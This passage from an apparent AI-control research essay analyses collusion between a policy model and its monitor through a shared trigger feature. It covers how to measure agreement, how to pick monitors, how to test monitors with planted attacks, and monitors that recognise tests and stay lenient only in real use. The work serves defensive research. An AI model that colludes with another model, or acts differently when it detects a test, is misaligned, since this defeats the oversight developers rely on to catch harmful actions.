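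Karne also evaluated pairs of monitors that flagged a request whenever either member did. When the pair's total false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, no such pair did better than the best single monitor. In most pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A developer comparing one monitor with several should hold the false-alarm rate of the whole group constant, not the rate of each monitor.

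No published experiment appears to measure c and d together while changing the monitor's prompt, fine-tuning it, replacing it with a different model and adding more monitors. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues came closest in *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026). They fine-tuned colluding monitors and measured the monitors' remaining collusion and their accuracy on other items, but not c on a trigger feature. Until someone runs such an experiment, the crossover points at 0.15 and 0.63 illustrate the method and shouldn't guide an actual choice.

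### The feature the models share most

A developer who doesn't know F can measure c only for a list of features that might be F. The average c over the list is a poor measure of safety, because colluding models need only one feature that they read alike. Suppose a policy and its monitor have a c of 0.6 on 199 features and 0.98 on one other. If they use that feature to collude and d is 0.9, their attacks succeed 98% of the time.

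Agreement between models varies by feature. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models looked for six kinds of synchronised behaviour in descriptions of human societies. Averaged over 21 pairs of models, kappa was 0.271 for singing together and 0.149 for moving together in general. The models agreed with each other less than human coders did on all six features, but this low agreement is only weak reassurance because the models also did the task poorly. A capable policy would have little reason to choose a trigger that models find hard to recognise.

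The most widely shared features may also be the hardest to change. In line with the earlier evidence, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that prompt wording generally affected models' classifications most on texts that people also find difficult, though this varied between model families. So a new prompt would probably affect clear-cut features least.

This changes which monitor the developer should choose. Suppose the three monitors in the example have a c of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 on the feature that each shares most with the policy. The crossover points then move from 0.15 and 0.63 to about 0.43 and 0.95, so the outside model is worth choosing only if nearly every attack involves collusion. If the colluders use a feature that all three monitors read exactly as the policy does, each monitor catches d(1 − q) of attacks, and the plain copy is best whatever q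 is. Accepting a lower detection rate in exchange for disagreement makes sense only if the colluders use a feature that the candidate monitors read differently from one another.

The colluders have to find the shared feature too. They can't run the developer's tests on each other, so they may settle on whatever stands out to them, even if another feature would give them a higher c. This helps a defender only if the list covers what stands out to models. People and models may find different things salient, as Aharon and colleagues point out, so a list written by people could miss F. The developer could ask many models, preferably including relatives of the policy, to suggest features, but a colluding model might leave F out.

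A second reply is that testing a sample of features gives some information about the rest. If the developer picks 100 features at random from all the possible ones and finds none with a c above 0.9, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the possible features have a c that high. But 3% of 10,000 possible features is 300, and colluding models would not choose a feature at random. The sample is more useful for comparing monitors. If one monitor has a lower c than another on nearly every tested feature, it probably has a lower c on most untested ones too, although the feature that each monitor shares most with the policy could be an exception.

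Long lists of features also produce false warnings. If the true c is 0.5 for all 200 features on a list and the developer uses 70 inputs for each, the highest measured value will be about 0.66 by chance. The developer should therefore retest the highest-scoring features on fresh inputs before rejecting a monitor.

### Answering a question about F and acting on it

So far, measuring c has meant asking each model whether an input has a feature. But collusion depends on what the models do when they encounter the feature in their work, which may not match their answers even if neither model is trying to deceive anyone.

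*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a similar gap in moral decisions, where a model may say an action is wrong as an observer but take it as the agent. A model's activations can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier reading a small Qwen model's activations separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. Two models could therefore give different answers about F and still respond to it the same way.

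Asking a monitor whether it would be lenient is even less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine kinds of test. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

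The developer can avoid relying on these answers by watching what the monitor does. For each feature on the list, the developer plants attacks in tasks that the policy reads as having it and records the share h that the monitor flags. If the monitor is colluding on that feature, h should be d(1 − c), so

c = 1 − h/d.

For example, if d is 0.9 and the monitor flags 45% of these attacks, c is 0.5. If the monitor isn't colluding on the feature, it flags a share d of the attacks and c is 0, even if it reads the feature exactly as the policy does. The method therefore detects active collusion but can't measure how easily collusion might arise.

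This test needs few attacks if the monitor is always lenient when the feature is present. An honest monitor with a d of 0.9 would miss five independent attacks in a row only once in 100,000 tries, so five misses would be strong evidence even after testing 1,000 features. The misses might have another cause, such as tasks that are unusually hard to check. Planting the same attacks in similar tasks without the feature would help rule this out.

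### Monitors that recognise a test

The method fails if the monitor can tell planted attacks from real ones, since it could inspect the planted ones honestly and be lenient only in real use. Models have some ability to do this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than its predecessors.

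A monitor may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the older one. Yet the newer version mentioned being tested, without being asked, in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

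Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary prompts in all six models they examined, but these signals had little relation to whether a model said it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a marker to its answer when it recognised a test. They tried several methods of predicting the marker from the model's internal activity, but none was reliable.

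A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two experiments on this. In one, models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In the other, recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were abilities that varied independently. Neither result is very reassuring about a colluding monitor, because it would have a reason to act on what it recognised.

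Developers can at least make planted attacks harder to spot. Li and colleagues found that how much a transcript looked like real use depended on which model wrote it, mainly because of writing style. Having another model rewrite the last few messages didn't remove the effect. A planted attack written by a model other than the policy could therefore stand out, so it would be safer to start from the policy's real work on a real task and change only the part that makes it harmful.
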